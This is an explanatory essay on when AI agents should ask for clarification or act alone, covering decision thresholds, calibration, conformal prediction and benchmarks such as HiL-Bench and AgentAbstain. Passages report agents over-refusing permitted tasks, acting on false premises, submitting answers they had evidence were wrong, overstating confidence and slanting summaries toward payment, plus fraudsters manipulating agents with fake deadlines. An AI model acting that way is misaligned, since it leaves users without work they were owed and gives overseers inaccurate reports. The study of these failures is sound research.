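Horvitz expected these thresholds to move with the situation. An unwanted action is worse when it interrupts someone concentrating on other work, so the threshold for acting rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help is then worse. LookOut's users could adjust the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. The system could also do only part of a task when it was uncertain. If it could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An accounts agent can similarly draft the £5,400 payment without sending it, which reduces L, so the agent can reasonably proceed with less confidence.

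### The value of information

The simple rule offers the agent one action and one question. In practice there may be several of each, and decision theorists compare them by the value of information, an idea that Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed in 1961 and Ronald Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, adapt it to language-model agents. Let b be the agent's current beliefs about what the user wants, and let V(b) be the expected utility of the best action under those beliefs. A question q might bring various answers y, each of which would change the beliefs to b_y. The value of the question is

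VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b),

the average value of deciding after the answer minus the value of deciding now. The agent should ask the question with the largest value, provided that this exceeds the cost of asking.

A question has value only if at least one possible answer would change what the agent does. An agent handling an invoice could ask the supplier why prices went up, and the reply might resolve much of its uncertainty about the supplier's business, but the question has no value if the agent would pay the invoice whatever the reply.

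Suppose the agent can either pay the £5,400 or dispute the extra £400. Paying when the rise is invalid loses £400. Disputing a valid rise costs £60 in staff time and goodwill. If the agent is 90% sure that the rise is valid, paying has an expected cost of £40 and disputing has one of £54, so the agent should pay if it can't ask anyone. If it can ask a buyer who is certain to know whether the rise is valid, the answer would remove the £40 expected cost, so asking is well worth it at a cost of £5.

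If the agent is only 50% sure, its best choice without asking is to dispute, at an expected cost of £30, so the buyer's answer is worth £30. The simple rule would value the answer at £200 because it ignores the cheaper option of disputing. Asking is worth most, about £52, when the agent is 87% sure and the two actions are almost equally good. The agent should dispute without asking when it is less than about 8% sure, ask when it is between 8% and 98.75% sure, and pay without asking above that. This pattern matches Horvitz's two thresholds.

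Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one game, diagnosing a disease earned ten times the reward of guessing an animal. The best fixed confidence threshold there fell from 90% to 50% when the penalty for each question rose tenfold, as expected from the ratio c/L. The method adjusted without retuning, but it still asked too many questions when the penalty was very high. At the highest penalty tested, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. The experiments used questions chosen in advance and applied the same penalty to each, so they do not show how well an agent would come up with its own questions or judge a busy person's patience.

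Some researchers train agents to reduce uncertainty without considering what is at stake. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) rewarded a question-asking model based on how much each answer raised the probability it assigned to the user's true goal. Across five agent models, success on simulated customer-service tasks rose by 3.7%, with an average of 0.3 extra steps. However, the reward has no term for stakes, so an answer that reduces uncertainty by a given amount earns the same reward whether £10 or £400 is at stake.

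Asking is also less valuable when the user can correct a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that includes the user's likely corrections in the value of acting. In a question-answering test where a simulated user could easily reject a wrong answer, the method often rated asking a question as no better than answering at once. In a separate test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to clarify, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asked. Language models played the users in these tests, and real users may overlook errors that a simulated user reports.

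The option to cancel an action reduces L only to the extent that someone notices the errors and cancels them. Suppose the invoice payment waits in a queue until evening and the manager can cancel it at a cost of £2. If she notices every error, L is £2 and the agent should never spend £5 on a question. If she notices only nine errors in ten, the average cost of an error is 0.9 × £2 + 0.1 × £400, or £41.80, and the agent needs to be 88% sure to pay without asking.

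### The economic case for discretion

Economists reached a related conclusion by studying firms. They call someone who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the person the agent acts for the principal. Bengt Holmström modelled a principal who lacks information the agent has and sets a range of decisions from which the agent may choose. The less the principal knows relative to the agent, the wider the range should be, provided that their aims are close.

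Suppose a manager has to set a fair price, her own estimate is typically £150 out, and losses grow with the square of the error. A buyer knows the fair price exactly but favours the supplier by £50. The average loss is proportional to 150², or 22,500, if the manager decides alone, and to 50², or 2,500, if the buyer decides. The manager should delegate as long as the buyer's bias is smaller than her own typical error.

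In 2002, Wouter Dessein examined whether a manager should ask her buyer for the facts and decide herself, or let the buyer decide. If she asks, a buyer who wants a slightly higher price than she does has a reason to slant the report. She knows this and discounts what he says, so some of his information is lost. If she delegates, she gives up some control, but the decision uses everything the buyer knows. Dessein found that delegation is better unless the difference in their aims is large relative to the manager's uncertainty.

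This fits the threshold rule once the principal's lack of information is taken into account, though it seems to conflict with the advice to ask when unsure. A manager who has not seen the correspondence will catch fewer of the agent's errors, which lowers h, and will need longer to form a view, which raises c. Both changes lower the threshold for acting without asking. If she would catch only one wrong payment in ten, the threshold for the £400 error drops from 98.75% to 87.5%. The agent's better information also raises p, so p is more likely to exceed the threshold.

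The condition about aims has a counterpart in the rule, because p is the probability that the action is right by the principal's standards. An agent trained to clear as many invoices as possible may know the facts perfectly and still pay an invoice the company would rather dispute, and knowing more about prices would not raise p. Its summary for the manager may also favor payment, which would lower h, so neither letting the agent decide nor having it ask the manager would work well. The principal's ignorance varies by question. A manager may know less than the agent about what is in the inbox, but she knows far more about whether she wants a quarrel with this supplier. The economic argument therefore supports letting an agent resolve uncertainty about evidence more than uncertainty about what the request means.

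*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) applies this literature to AI, using Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager who approves whatever the agent proposes keeps only formal authority. Dixon proposes giving an AI recommendation a weight between 0 and 1, with the remainder going to an independently validated alternative. The weight should depend mainly on outside evidence of reliability and much less on the system's stated confidence. In simulations, adjusting the weight over time worked best when the AI's quality was changing or good, while simply shrinking towards the alternative worked best when the AI was persistently poor. Weighting suits a forecast or an investment portfolio but not the invoice, because the company either has authority to pay the extra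 £400 or does not.

### Where the rule breaks down

L must be measured in the same units as c. An accountant can calculate the loss from an overpayment, but nobody can say convincingly how many minutes of a clerk's time equal the exposure of an employee's medical records. If a designer enters a guess, the resulting threshold will look more precise than it is.

Rare disasters can also make the average error far more expensive than the typical one. Suppose that of 1,000 errors, 999 cost £10 each and one costs £1 million. A designer who works from the typical error would set the threshold at 50%, but the average error costs about £1,010, which puts the correct threshold at about 99.5%. If a single mistake could cost £10 million, the agent would have to be wrong less than once in two million actions, and an organisation is unlikely to have enough comparable cases to establish such a rate. Even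 with perfect figures, few owners would accept minimising the average loss, because it treats a small chance of bankruptcy as equivalent to regular small losses.

Sometimes one party saves the cost of asking and another suffers from the error, as happened with Robodebt. An agency that counts only its own budget would price a wrongful debt at little more than the cost of a later refund and compare that with the wages of an investigating officer. On those figures, it should automate. L would leave out the distress and expense of the person who receives the demand. Including them would correct the calculation, but the agency has no incentive to include them, and the recipient has not agreed to bear the risk.

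Delay makes c hard to fix in advance. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) treats interruption and waiting as the costs of asking mid-task, and cites research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people work. Waiting can cost much more than the interruption. If the supplier charges a £35 fee for late payment and the manager will not reply before the deadline, asking costs £40 instead of £5, and the threshold falls from 98.75% to 90%. This is reasonable if the deadline is real, but a fraudster can write "pay by five o'clock or we stop deliveries" to raise the apparent cost of asking and so lower the confidence the agent needs to pay without asking.

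An unreliable p does the most damage when the stakes are highest. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate shifts the effective threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias. If the agent overstates its confidence by four points, it will pay the £5,400 when its true chance of being right is as low as 94.75%, accepting an expected loss of £21 to avoid a £5 question. With the same bias and a £10 error, it would accept an expected loss of £5.40, only 40p more than the cost of asking.

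Chow's rule has the same weakness. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that the rule is unsuitable when confidence scores are estimated from data, as a language model's always are. Shaikh similarly concludes that improving calibration helps more than improving the decision rule, and that confidently wrong answers are the main obstacle.

An experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju distinguishes errors in estimating accuracy from errors in calculating expected cost. They trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read an accuracy figure from the prompt, calculate the expected cost and decide whether to escalate. With the figure supplied, the model chose correctly in almost every case, including in a field it had not been trained on. Without the figure, its arithmetic was still correct, but it produced its own accuracy figure, usually too optimistic, and chose correctly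 about 84% of the time. Where an error cost four times as much as escalating, so that the exact accuracy figure mattered, it chose correctly in only 48–68% of cases.

### Why designers turn to fixed prohibitions

These failures share a cause: the threshold rule depends on numbers that, for the most serious actions, are missing, disputed or open to manipulation. A fixed prohibition, such as "never pay more than the order total without approval", needs no estimate of p or L because it sets the threshold at 100%, so no level of confidence is enough. Neither a forged deadline nor a persuasive email that raises the agent's confidence can weaken it, as long as the payment system enforces the limit and the agent cannot alter the order.

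The prohibition leads to many unnecessary questions. Suppose the company receives 2,000 invoices a year, each with a £400 discrepancy, the agent handles 99.9% of them correctly, and the reviewer makes no mistakes. Acting alone would cost an average of 40p per invoice, while asking costs £5, so the prohibition wastes £9,200 a year. But if the agent's true accuracy is 95%, acting alone would cost £40,000 a year and asking £10,000. A company that cannot tell which of these agents it has may reasonably accept the £9,200 cost to avoid the risk of losing an extra £30,000.

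The premium grows with the number of prohibitions. Each one sends more cases to the same people, who then have less time per case and catch fewer errors, so c rises and h falls for every other question the agent asks. Prohibiting the agent from paying £10 discrepancies would cost the company £5 per case to prevent losses of at most £10. Those cases are better left to the threshold rule, which lets a moderately reliable agent pay without asking.

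## How a system estimates its own uncertainty

The threshold rule compares the burden of asking with the chance that the agent is right, p, and assumes that p is known. Nobody can observe p for a single decision, so software has to estimate it from observable evidence, such as a confidence score the model generates for its own decision or a record of earlier mistakes. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) sorts the available methods into four families, which have different requirements and fail in different ways.

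### Four ways to get a number

The method that needs the least extra computation is to ask the model. The prompt tells the agent to include a number between 0 and 1 with each action it proposes, in the same text. For the £5,400 invoice, the agent might propose payment and report 0.95. That figure isn't guaranteed to match how often such payments are correct, and it is usually too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2022 finding by Kadavath and colleagues that large models were roughly accurate about their own chances on multiple-choice questions, but that training on human feedback could make their stated confidence less reliable. Matsnev suspects that the response format also contributes, because a model that has already written down an action tends to justify it when explaining its confidence.

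Another method is to run the model several times on the same input and count how often the results agree. If seven runs out of ten propose paying the invoice and three propose disputing it, the estimate for paying is 0.7. The software has to decide which results count as the same. It can group factual answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. The spread across the groups is called semantic entropy. Actions are harder to group. Paying £5,400 directly and amending the order to £5,400 before paying move the same amount of money, but only the amendment bypasses the company's 2% rule. Ten runs also use ten times as much computation as one, at every step of the task. Agreement measures only consistency, so if the email about the price rise is misleading, all ten runs may make the same mistake.

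Token probabilities can be used to estimate uncertainty without repeated runs. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each. Multiplying these gives a probability for the whole output, but the product shrinks as the text gets longer. Five tokens at 95% each give 77%, while twenty give 36%, although the longer text may be no more doubtful. The probability is also split between different wordings of the same action. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) avoids both problems by having the model list possible actions under the letters A to D, adding "an option not listed here" as E, and reading the probability of each letter. This introduces a smaller problem, because GPT-3.5 favoured D and E over A and B. According to Matsnev, most commercial model services also do not provide the probabilities the method needs.

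The remaining family of methods trains a separate model to predict the probability that a new action will fail. The training data are past runs labelled as successes or failures, with features such as token probabilities or the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output). Activations can hold information that the output lacks. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers trained on activations distinguished questions that a larger model could answer from questions that nobody could. But somebody has to label the runs, and an agent that is wrong 1% of the time produces only ten failures per thousand runs to train on. The predictor may also stop working when the company changes suppliers, procedures or the underlying model.

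Stated confidence, repeated samples and token probabilities all depend on what the model has read. If the model has read an email announcing a price rise, but a second email withdrawing it is in a colleague's inbox, none of the three estimates will reflect the withdrawal. A trained predictor could do better, but only if similar cases had gone wrong before and someone had recorded them.

### Calibration

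An estimate is calibrated if, among all the actions to which the agent assigns confidence p, a fraction p succeed:

Pr(success | confidence = p) = p.

A company can check this by grouping past cases by stated confidence and counting the successes in each group. In the invented record below, an agent has handled 1,000 invoices.

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Handled correctly | Actual success | Gap |
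|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 | 66 | 66% | 4 points |
| 90% | 300 | 240 | 80% | 10 points |
| 99% | 600 | 558 | 93% | 6 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 0.1 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 6, or 7 points, usually written 0.07. The figure depends partly on how the analyst groups the cases, and Lin and colleagues note that this choice can change which method ranks best.

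A difference of seven points becomes expensive when the company applies the threshold. If an error costs £400 and a question costs £5, the agent should act alone only when its probability of being right is above 98.75%. It reports 99% confidence on 600 invoices, so it pays them all without asking. It is wrong on 42, which costs £16,800 if each has £400 at stake. Asking about all 600 would have cost £3,000.

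The company can correct the scores by reading 99% as 93% and 90% as 80%, which statisticians call recalibration. The agent would then ask about every £400 discrepancy. Where an error costs £40, it could still settle cases in the 93% group without asking, because the threshold there is 87.5%. But recalibration can't separate cases that received the same score, so it can't distinguish the 42 bad invoices in the top group from the 558 good ones.

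A useful score must also rank right actions above wrong ones, which calibration alone does not ensure. The agent in the table succeeds 86.4% of the time overall, so if it reported 86.4% for every invoice, it would be perfectly calibrated but would not help in choosing which invoices to check. The standard measure of ranking, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Good ranking is enough for ordering a clerk's review queue, but the threshold rule requires calibrated scores. Xia and colleagues note more generally that a signal may suit one use and fail another.

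*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes methods whose confidence matches average accuracy across many questions but which struggle to tell a right line of reasoning from a wrong one on a single question. An agent deciding whether to pay or dispute an invoice needs to make that distinction for that invoice, so a low expected calibration error (ECE) over last year's invoices would not show whether its confidence scores help.

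Matsnev measured both properties in agents that stated their own confidence. With GPT-5.1, the ECE ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across three prompting methods and five sets of tasks, and stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate in every case. The scores sometimes seemed much better at ranking runs. On a set of simulated household tasks, one method's confidence scores, multiplied together over each run and adjusted for its length, gave a ROC-AUC of 0.909. But when Matsnev replaced the scores with random numbers, the ROC-AUC was 0.916, and a formula that used only the number of steps reached 0.957. Failed runs were longer, and the multiplied scores still depended on run length. Lin and colleagues also found, with four models, that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. A vendor's claim that confidence scores predict failure therefore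 means little without a comparison against run length.

High thresholds also take many trials to verify. If an agent's true success rate in some group of invoices were exactly 98.75%, it would still get 239 in a row right about 5% of the time. A company would therefore need roughly that many consecutive successes in the group to conclude, with the usual 95% confidence, that the agent clears the threshold.

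### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that works even with badly calibrated scores. It uses past cases to set a cut-off for a shortlist of actions, so that the shortlist includes the correct action at a chosen rate, without turning the scores into accurate probabilities. Ren and colleagues believed they were the first to use it for planning with language models. Their robot planner, KnowNo, acts when the shortlist has only one action and otherwise asks a person.

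The accounts department could try this with nine past invoices for which a clerk has recorded the correct action. The company wants the correct action on the shortlist at least 80% of the time, so the permitted failure rate ε is 0.2.

1. Collect scored past cases. The model scores every possible action for each invoice, and the company notes the score of the correct one. From highest to lowest, these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
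2. Set the cut-off. With N past cases, take the score at rank (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth-highest score is 0.30.
3. Score the new case and keep every action that reaches the cut-off. For the £5,400 invoice, suppose that paying in full scores 0.48, paying £5,000 and disputing the rest 0.35, amending the order 0.12, and writing a summary 0.05. The first two stay.
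4. Act if exactly one action remains. Two remain here, so the agent asks the manager to choose between them. If paying had scored 0.81 and nothing else had reached 0.30, it would have paid.

If the new invoice comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its correct action is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties), and it reaches the cut-off in eight of them. This holds even if the scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make the shortlists longer, which leads to more questions.

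Stated exactly, if the past cases and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, then

Pr(the correct action is on the shortlist) ≥ 1 − ε.

The probability covers the random draw of both the past cases and the new one. If a company sets its cut-off once from an unlucky sample and reuses it, the error can affect every later decision. Ren and colleagues therefore set a more cautious cut-off from 400 past cases, so that the promised rate holds for 99% of the samples they might have drawn. Labelling those cases took about an hour and a half for single decisions and four hours for tasks with several steps. Stricter targets need more cases. For a rate of 98.75%, the formula requires at least 79 cases, and with fewer the agent must keep every action as an option and always ask.

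In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food for a simulated person whose preferences the model only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75%, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks and asked for help at 58% of steps. The comparison method, which added options until their raw scores reached a set total, completed 72% and asked at 72% of steps. Without help, the robot completed 38%. Although KnowNo asked for help less often than the comparison method, it still needed a person at some point in 92% of trials. In a separate kitchen test with a target of 85%, replacing the PaLM-2L model with GPT-3.5 raised the share of cases needing help from 67% to 86%, but the planner still met the target.

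Extending the guarantee from shortlists to finished tasks requires further assumptions, which Ren and colleagues list as limitations. The person must pick the correct action whenever it is offered, which amounts to setting h, the share of errors a reviewer catches, to 100%. The text given to the model must describe the situation correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out its plan.

The requirement that new cases resemble old ones is harder to meet in a business than in a laboratory. A new supplier, a burst of inflation or a fraudster who has learned which emails persuade the agent would all violate it. So would replacing the model, because the cut-off came from the old model's scores. The steps within a single task are not independent cases either, because each depends on the ones before it. Ren and colleagues therefore treated a whole sequence of steps as one case and scored it by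 its lowest-scoring step.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is for the average across cases. If 90% of invoices are routine and the shortlist always includes the correct action for them, it can omit the correct action for half of the others and still include it 95% of the time overall. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses conformal methods to decide when a group of models should hand a question to a person, warns that its method does not guarantee safety for individual cases or subgroups. A company worried about £400 discrepancies would have to calibrate separately on invoices that have them.

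The average also includes the cases that go to a person. With 1,000 invoices and ε at 5%, the correct action may be missing from about 50 shortlists. If the agent asks a person about 800 invoices and settles 200 alone, all 50 could be among the 200, which is a 25% error rate on the decisions that nobody checked. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls the error rate among the answers that the system gives, which is closer to what a delegation boundary requires. Researchers have also begun to apply such controls to language models' tool calls, as in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026).

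### Why one score is not enough

An agent can be confident about how to do a task but wrong about whether anyone asked for it. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that £5,400 is the agreed price and that the payment will go to the right account. If there is a 60% chance that "sort out this invoice" meant "pay it", the chance that paying is right is 0.6 × 0.99, or about 59%. The threshold rule applies to the 59%, but an agent asked how confident it is in the payment may report the 99%, because the question assumes that the agent understood the request correctly. Even a report of 59% would not show whether the agent should ask the manager or search the records.

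A model's uncertainty score may barely change when information is missing. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice medical questions and found that removing key details changed their measured uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. The tests used single questions, so they don't show how an agent with tools would behave, but they are a reason to ask directly whether information is missing.

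Matsnev had agents report two numbers at each step. Action confidence is the chance that the action helps, given the agent's current understanding of the task. Request uncertainty runs from 0, when the request has exactly one correct interpretation, to 1, when it leaves out critical details. The agent estimates request uncertainty before it chooses an action, and must ask for clarification if the estimate is 0.5 or higher.

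The experiments used five models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, GLM-4.7, Qwen3.5-35B and GPT-OSS-120B) and two simulated settings, online shopping and household chores. Matsnev made half the tasks ambiguous by deleting details such as a product's colour or the object to be moved. One baseline agent reported a single confidence score, and the other also kept its earlier scores and explanations in its history. Agents in all three conditions could ask for clarification.

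The outcome measure was F1, which combines the share of the agent's questions that were about ambiguous tasks with the share of ambiguous tasks that the agent asked about.

| Average F1 over five models | Single score | Single score kept in history | Two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Household chores | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The averages do not show how much the models differed. In the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 reached 0.76 with two scores, while GPT-5.1 reached 0.15 and asked questions on about one in ten ambiguous tasks. DeepSeek's model asked questions on 93% of the ambiguous household tasks, but 41% of its questions concerned tasks that were clear. Its success rate was 23% with two scores, compared with 54% with one.

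The two-score prompt also had more detailed instructions, which may account for some of the gain. It described what an ambiguous request looks like, told the agent to be meticulous about ambiguity, and ordered it to ask above the threshold, while the baseline prompts had one sentence on the subject. Testing the same instructions with a single score would have separated the two effects.

Matsnev also reports that extra self-assessment interfered with the tasks. Average success across all the models and five sets of tasks fell from 28.6% with a single score to 27.8% with the history and 27.0% with two scores, though differences that small could be due to chance. The drop was much larger for GPT-5.1 on a set of simulated websites, from 32.1% to 19.2%. In runs that failed only under the two-score prompt, the agent often spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was clear and little on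 the action.

The two scores, like the entropy formula of Li and colleagues, leave out permission, which still needs a separate check.

### Scoring questions by information gain

Once an agent has detected doubt about the request, it must find a question that reduces it. Deng and colleagues trained their question-asking model to do this with a reward based on information gain. If G is a written statement of the user's true goal, L its length in tokens, x the conversation so far, Q the question and A the answer, the reward is

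R = (1/L) [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)].

Dividing by L stops long goals from dominating the reward. If the model gave each word of the true goal a typical probability of 0.5 before the exchange and 0.8 after it, the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47. Staying silent earns zero, and a question that makes the goal harder to predict earns a negative reward. During training, a simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, because revealing them in reply to vague questions would have led to those questions being rewarded too.

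The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 500 recorded retail tasks to ask clarifying questions. They attached it to five agents, built on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4-32B, and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. Average success was 23.6% with no clarifying questions, 23.0% when an untrained Qwen3-8B asked them, and 27.3% when the trained model did. The trained model also asked fewer questions per task, 1.2 compared with 2.6. Most of the gain came from the airline tasks, where success rose from 24.5% to 29.9%, which is fewer than three extra successes per agent on average.

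Another comparison supports the information-gain reward more directly. The researchers trained a version on a language model's ratings of how good each question was. With the Qwen3-8B agent, it matched the information-gain version on retail tasks, at 18.3%. On airline tasks it reached only 8.0%, against 17.3% for the information-gain version and 14.3% with no questions, so questions that a judge rated highly could still leave the agent worse off. Raising the maximum number of questions improved success up to a point, after which it levelled off or fell.

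Calculating the reward requires knowing the user's true goal, which is available in a benchmark but not in a working accounts department. The model therefore uses the formula only during training. Once deployed, it either asks a question or does not, and it gives the company no probability to compare with the 98.75% threshold.

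## Whether agents ask when they should

An organisation can judge a deployed agent by whether it asks a question or carries on, even when the agent's confidence scores are unreliable. Researchers test this by withholding information an agent needs, giving it a way to ask, and recording whether it does. Developers can also count how often agents stop to ask in everyday work. So far, agents' judgement has looked much worse in the tests than in the counts.

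### HiL-Bench

Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, built a test called *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from 300 tasks that leading models could already do (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026). Half the tasks are in software engineering and half are in writing database queries. Specialists planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, usually three to five in each.

In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing, such as the maximum length of a stop in a request to count "quick pit stops". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as a request to select "countries in the Middle East", a list that varies from one user to the next. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern Californian schools that names southern ones. The files don't contain the answer to any gap, and an agent cannot easily guess it. Reviewers rejected any gap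 that an experienced programmer could fill with a common default, such as three retries.

Agents find most of these gaps only during the work. In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions covering 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the task description. An organisation therefore cannot expect an agent to raise all its questions at the start. The agent handling the £5,400 invoice does not know about the price difference until it looks up the order.

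The agent asks questions through a tool that sends them to a simulated person, played by another language model. If a question targets a planted gap, the simulated person supplies the missing information. Otherwise the reply is always "irrelevant question". According to Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard page, the instructions tell every agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it cannot find something itself.

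### Ask-F1

Trinh and colleagues score the questions on two measures. Precision, P, is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of the gaps that the agent asks about. Their main score, Ask-F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The harmonic mean stays low if either measure is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, of which four uncover one different gap each. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.08 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which would make asking about everything look like a reasonable strategy.

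Ask-F1 gives every gap the same weight and penalizes every wasted question equally, so an agent would get the same credit for asking about a £10 discrepancy as for asking about a £400 one. The simulated person is also stricter than most colleagues. It rejects questions that are too broad and fills at most one gap per question, whereas a manager asked "is there anything odd about this order?" might well mention the price rise.

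### What the models scored

The researchers ran each model with complete information, and again with some information missing and the question tool available. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts was correct.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Database Ask-F1 | Coding, full information | Coding, had to ask | Coding Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
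| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |

The pass rates are low partly because an agent has to close every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, which have about four gaps each. If it had an independent 61% chance of closing each gap, it would close all four in 14% of attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time, which is close to its actual pass rate of 39.3%. A company usually gets only one attempt at a task, so in that respect the three-attempt figures overstate how well the models would do in practice.

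All four models did worse on coding. According to Scale AI, this is because programming tasks resemble others the models have seen, so the models fill gaps with common practice without noticing them. Database questions often depend on a company's own definitions, and it is more obvious when those are missing. By the same reasoning, an accounts agent might ask about an unfamiliar cost code but assume a meaning for "the new prices".

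Newer models have since replaced these four. On the paper's full leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of coding tasks, a large advance on the 9% that Claude Opus 4.6 passed. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 39%, the same as its predecessor, and its Ask-F1 fell from 57% to 51%. Scale AI's leaderboard gives margins of error of about five points either way for both Claude models, so the three-point difference between the Claude models' overall pass rates could be chance.

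Good questions did not always lead to successful tasks. GPT-5.5 had the highest Ask-F1 on database tasks, at 59%, but passed only 27% of them. It may have missed one gap in many tasks, or received the right answers and used them badly.

### How the models failed

Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed runs. In their failed runs, the GPT models mostly acted confidently on a false premise. An agent that does this doesn't recognize that it has anything to ask about. In one database task, GPT-5.4 used a column called "economic_resilience" to represent "stable economic conditions", although according to the documentation no such column existed.

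Claude Opus 4.6 more often detected a problem but did not raise it. When it could ask a person, it had 20 database failures in which it pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In eight of them, it submitted an answer despite explicit evidence that the answer was wrong. Twenty cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that detecting a gap and asking about it are separate skills. Telling an agent to "ask if you are unsure" might help if it detects gaps but stays silent.

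### How much asking helps

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much agents gain by asking questions. They took 500 real reports of software problems, which reviewers had checked for completeness, and had GPT-4o write a vaguer version of each. They tested six models in three settings. In the Full setting, the agent received the original report. In the Hidden setting, it received only the vague version and had nobody to ask. In the Interaction setting, it received the vague version and could question a simulated user who had the original.

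Asking questions raised success by up to 74% relative to the Hidden setting. When they asked, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. However, the prompt in this experiment required the models to ask. Without that instruction, they went ahead on most reports without asking.

Models also had difficulty telling vague reports from complete ones, even when the prompt encouraged them to ask questions. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 told them apart with notable accuracy, at 89% and 84%. An organisation could make its agent ask about every task, but it would then also get questions about tasks that were already fully specified.

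An answer is useful only if it changes what the agent does. In about 19% of cases, Qwen 3 Coder asked the simulated user, who knew the answer, which files needed changing. It solved 52% of those cases, compared with 55% of the rest. The researchers found that it often used up turns searching the code again for what the user had just told it.

The vague reports left out more error messages and code excerpts than vague reports written by people usually do, so asking may help less in ordinary work. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise agents' success by about 15 percentage points, and clarifying unclear context would raise it by about 8. Clarification would do much less to stop agents from violating constraints, such as a limit on what they may change.

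### Tasks in matched pairs

Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the test cannot show whether an agent proceeds when nothing is missing. AgentAbstain, the set of 263 paired tasks from Liu and colleagues, tests both for stopping unnecessarily and for continuing when the agent should stop or ask. In the original version of one task, an agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 version and then write a briefing from it. In the altered version, the file is labelled 2024 but the official register lists the approved version as 2025, so the agent should stop or ask.

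An agent earns credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts at random with probability a gets both versions right with probability a(1 − a), which is at most 25%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired score of the 17 models, 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have completed. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, with a very different pattern of errors. It held back on 79.0% of the tasks it should not have completed and completed 76.5% of those it should have, while Gemini held back on 65.4% and completed 90.5%. Gemini would therefore take more unwanted actions and Claude would leave more work unfinished, and comparing only the paired scores would miss this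 difference. Which model is better for a company depends on how much harm each kind of error would do.

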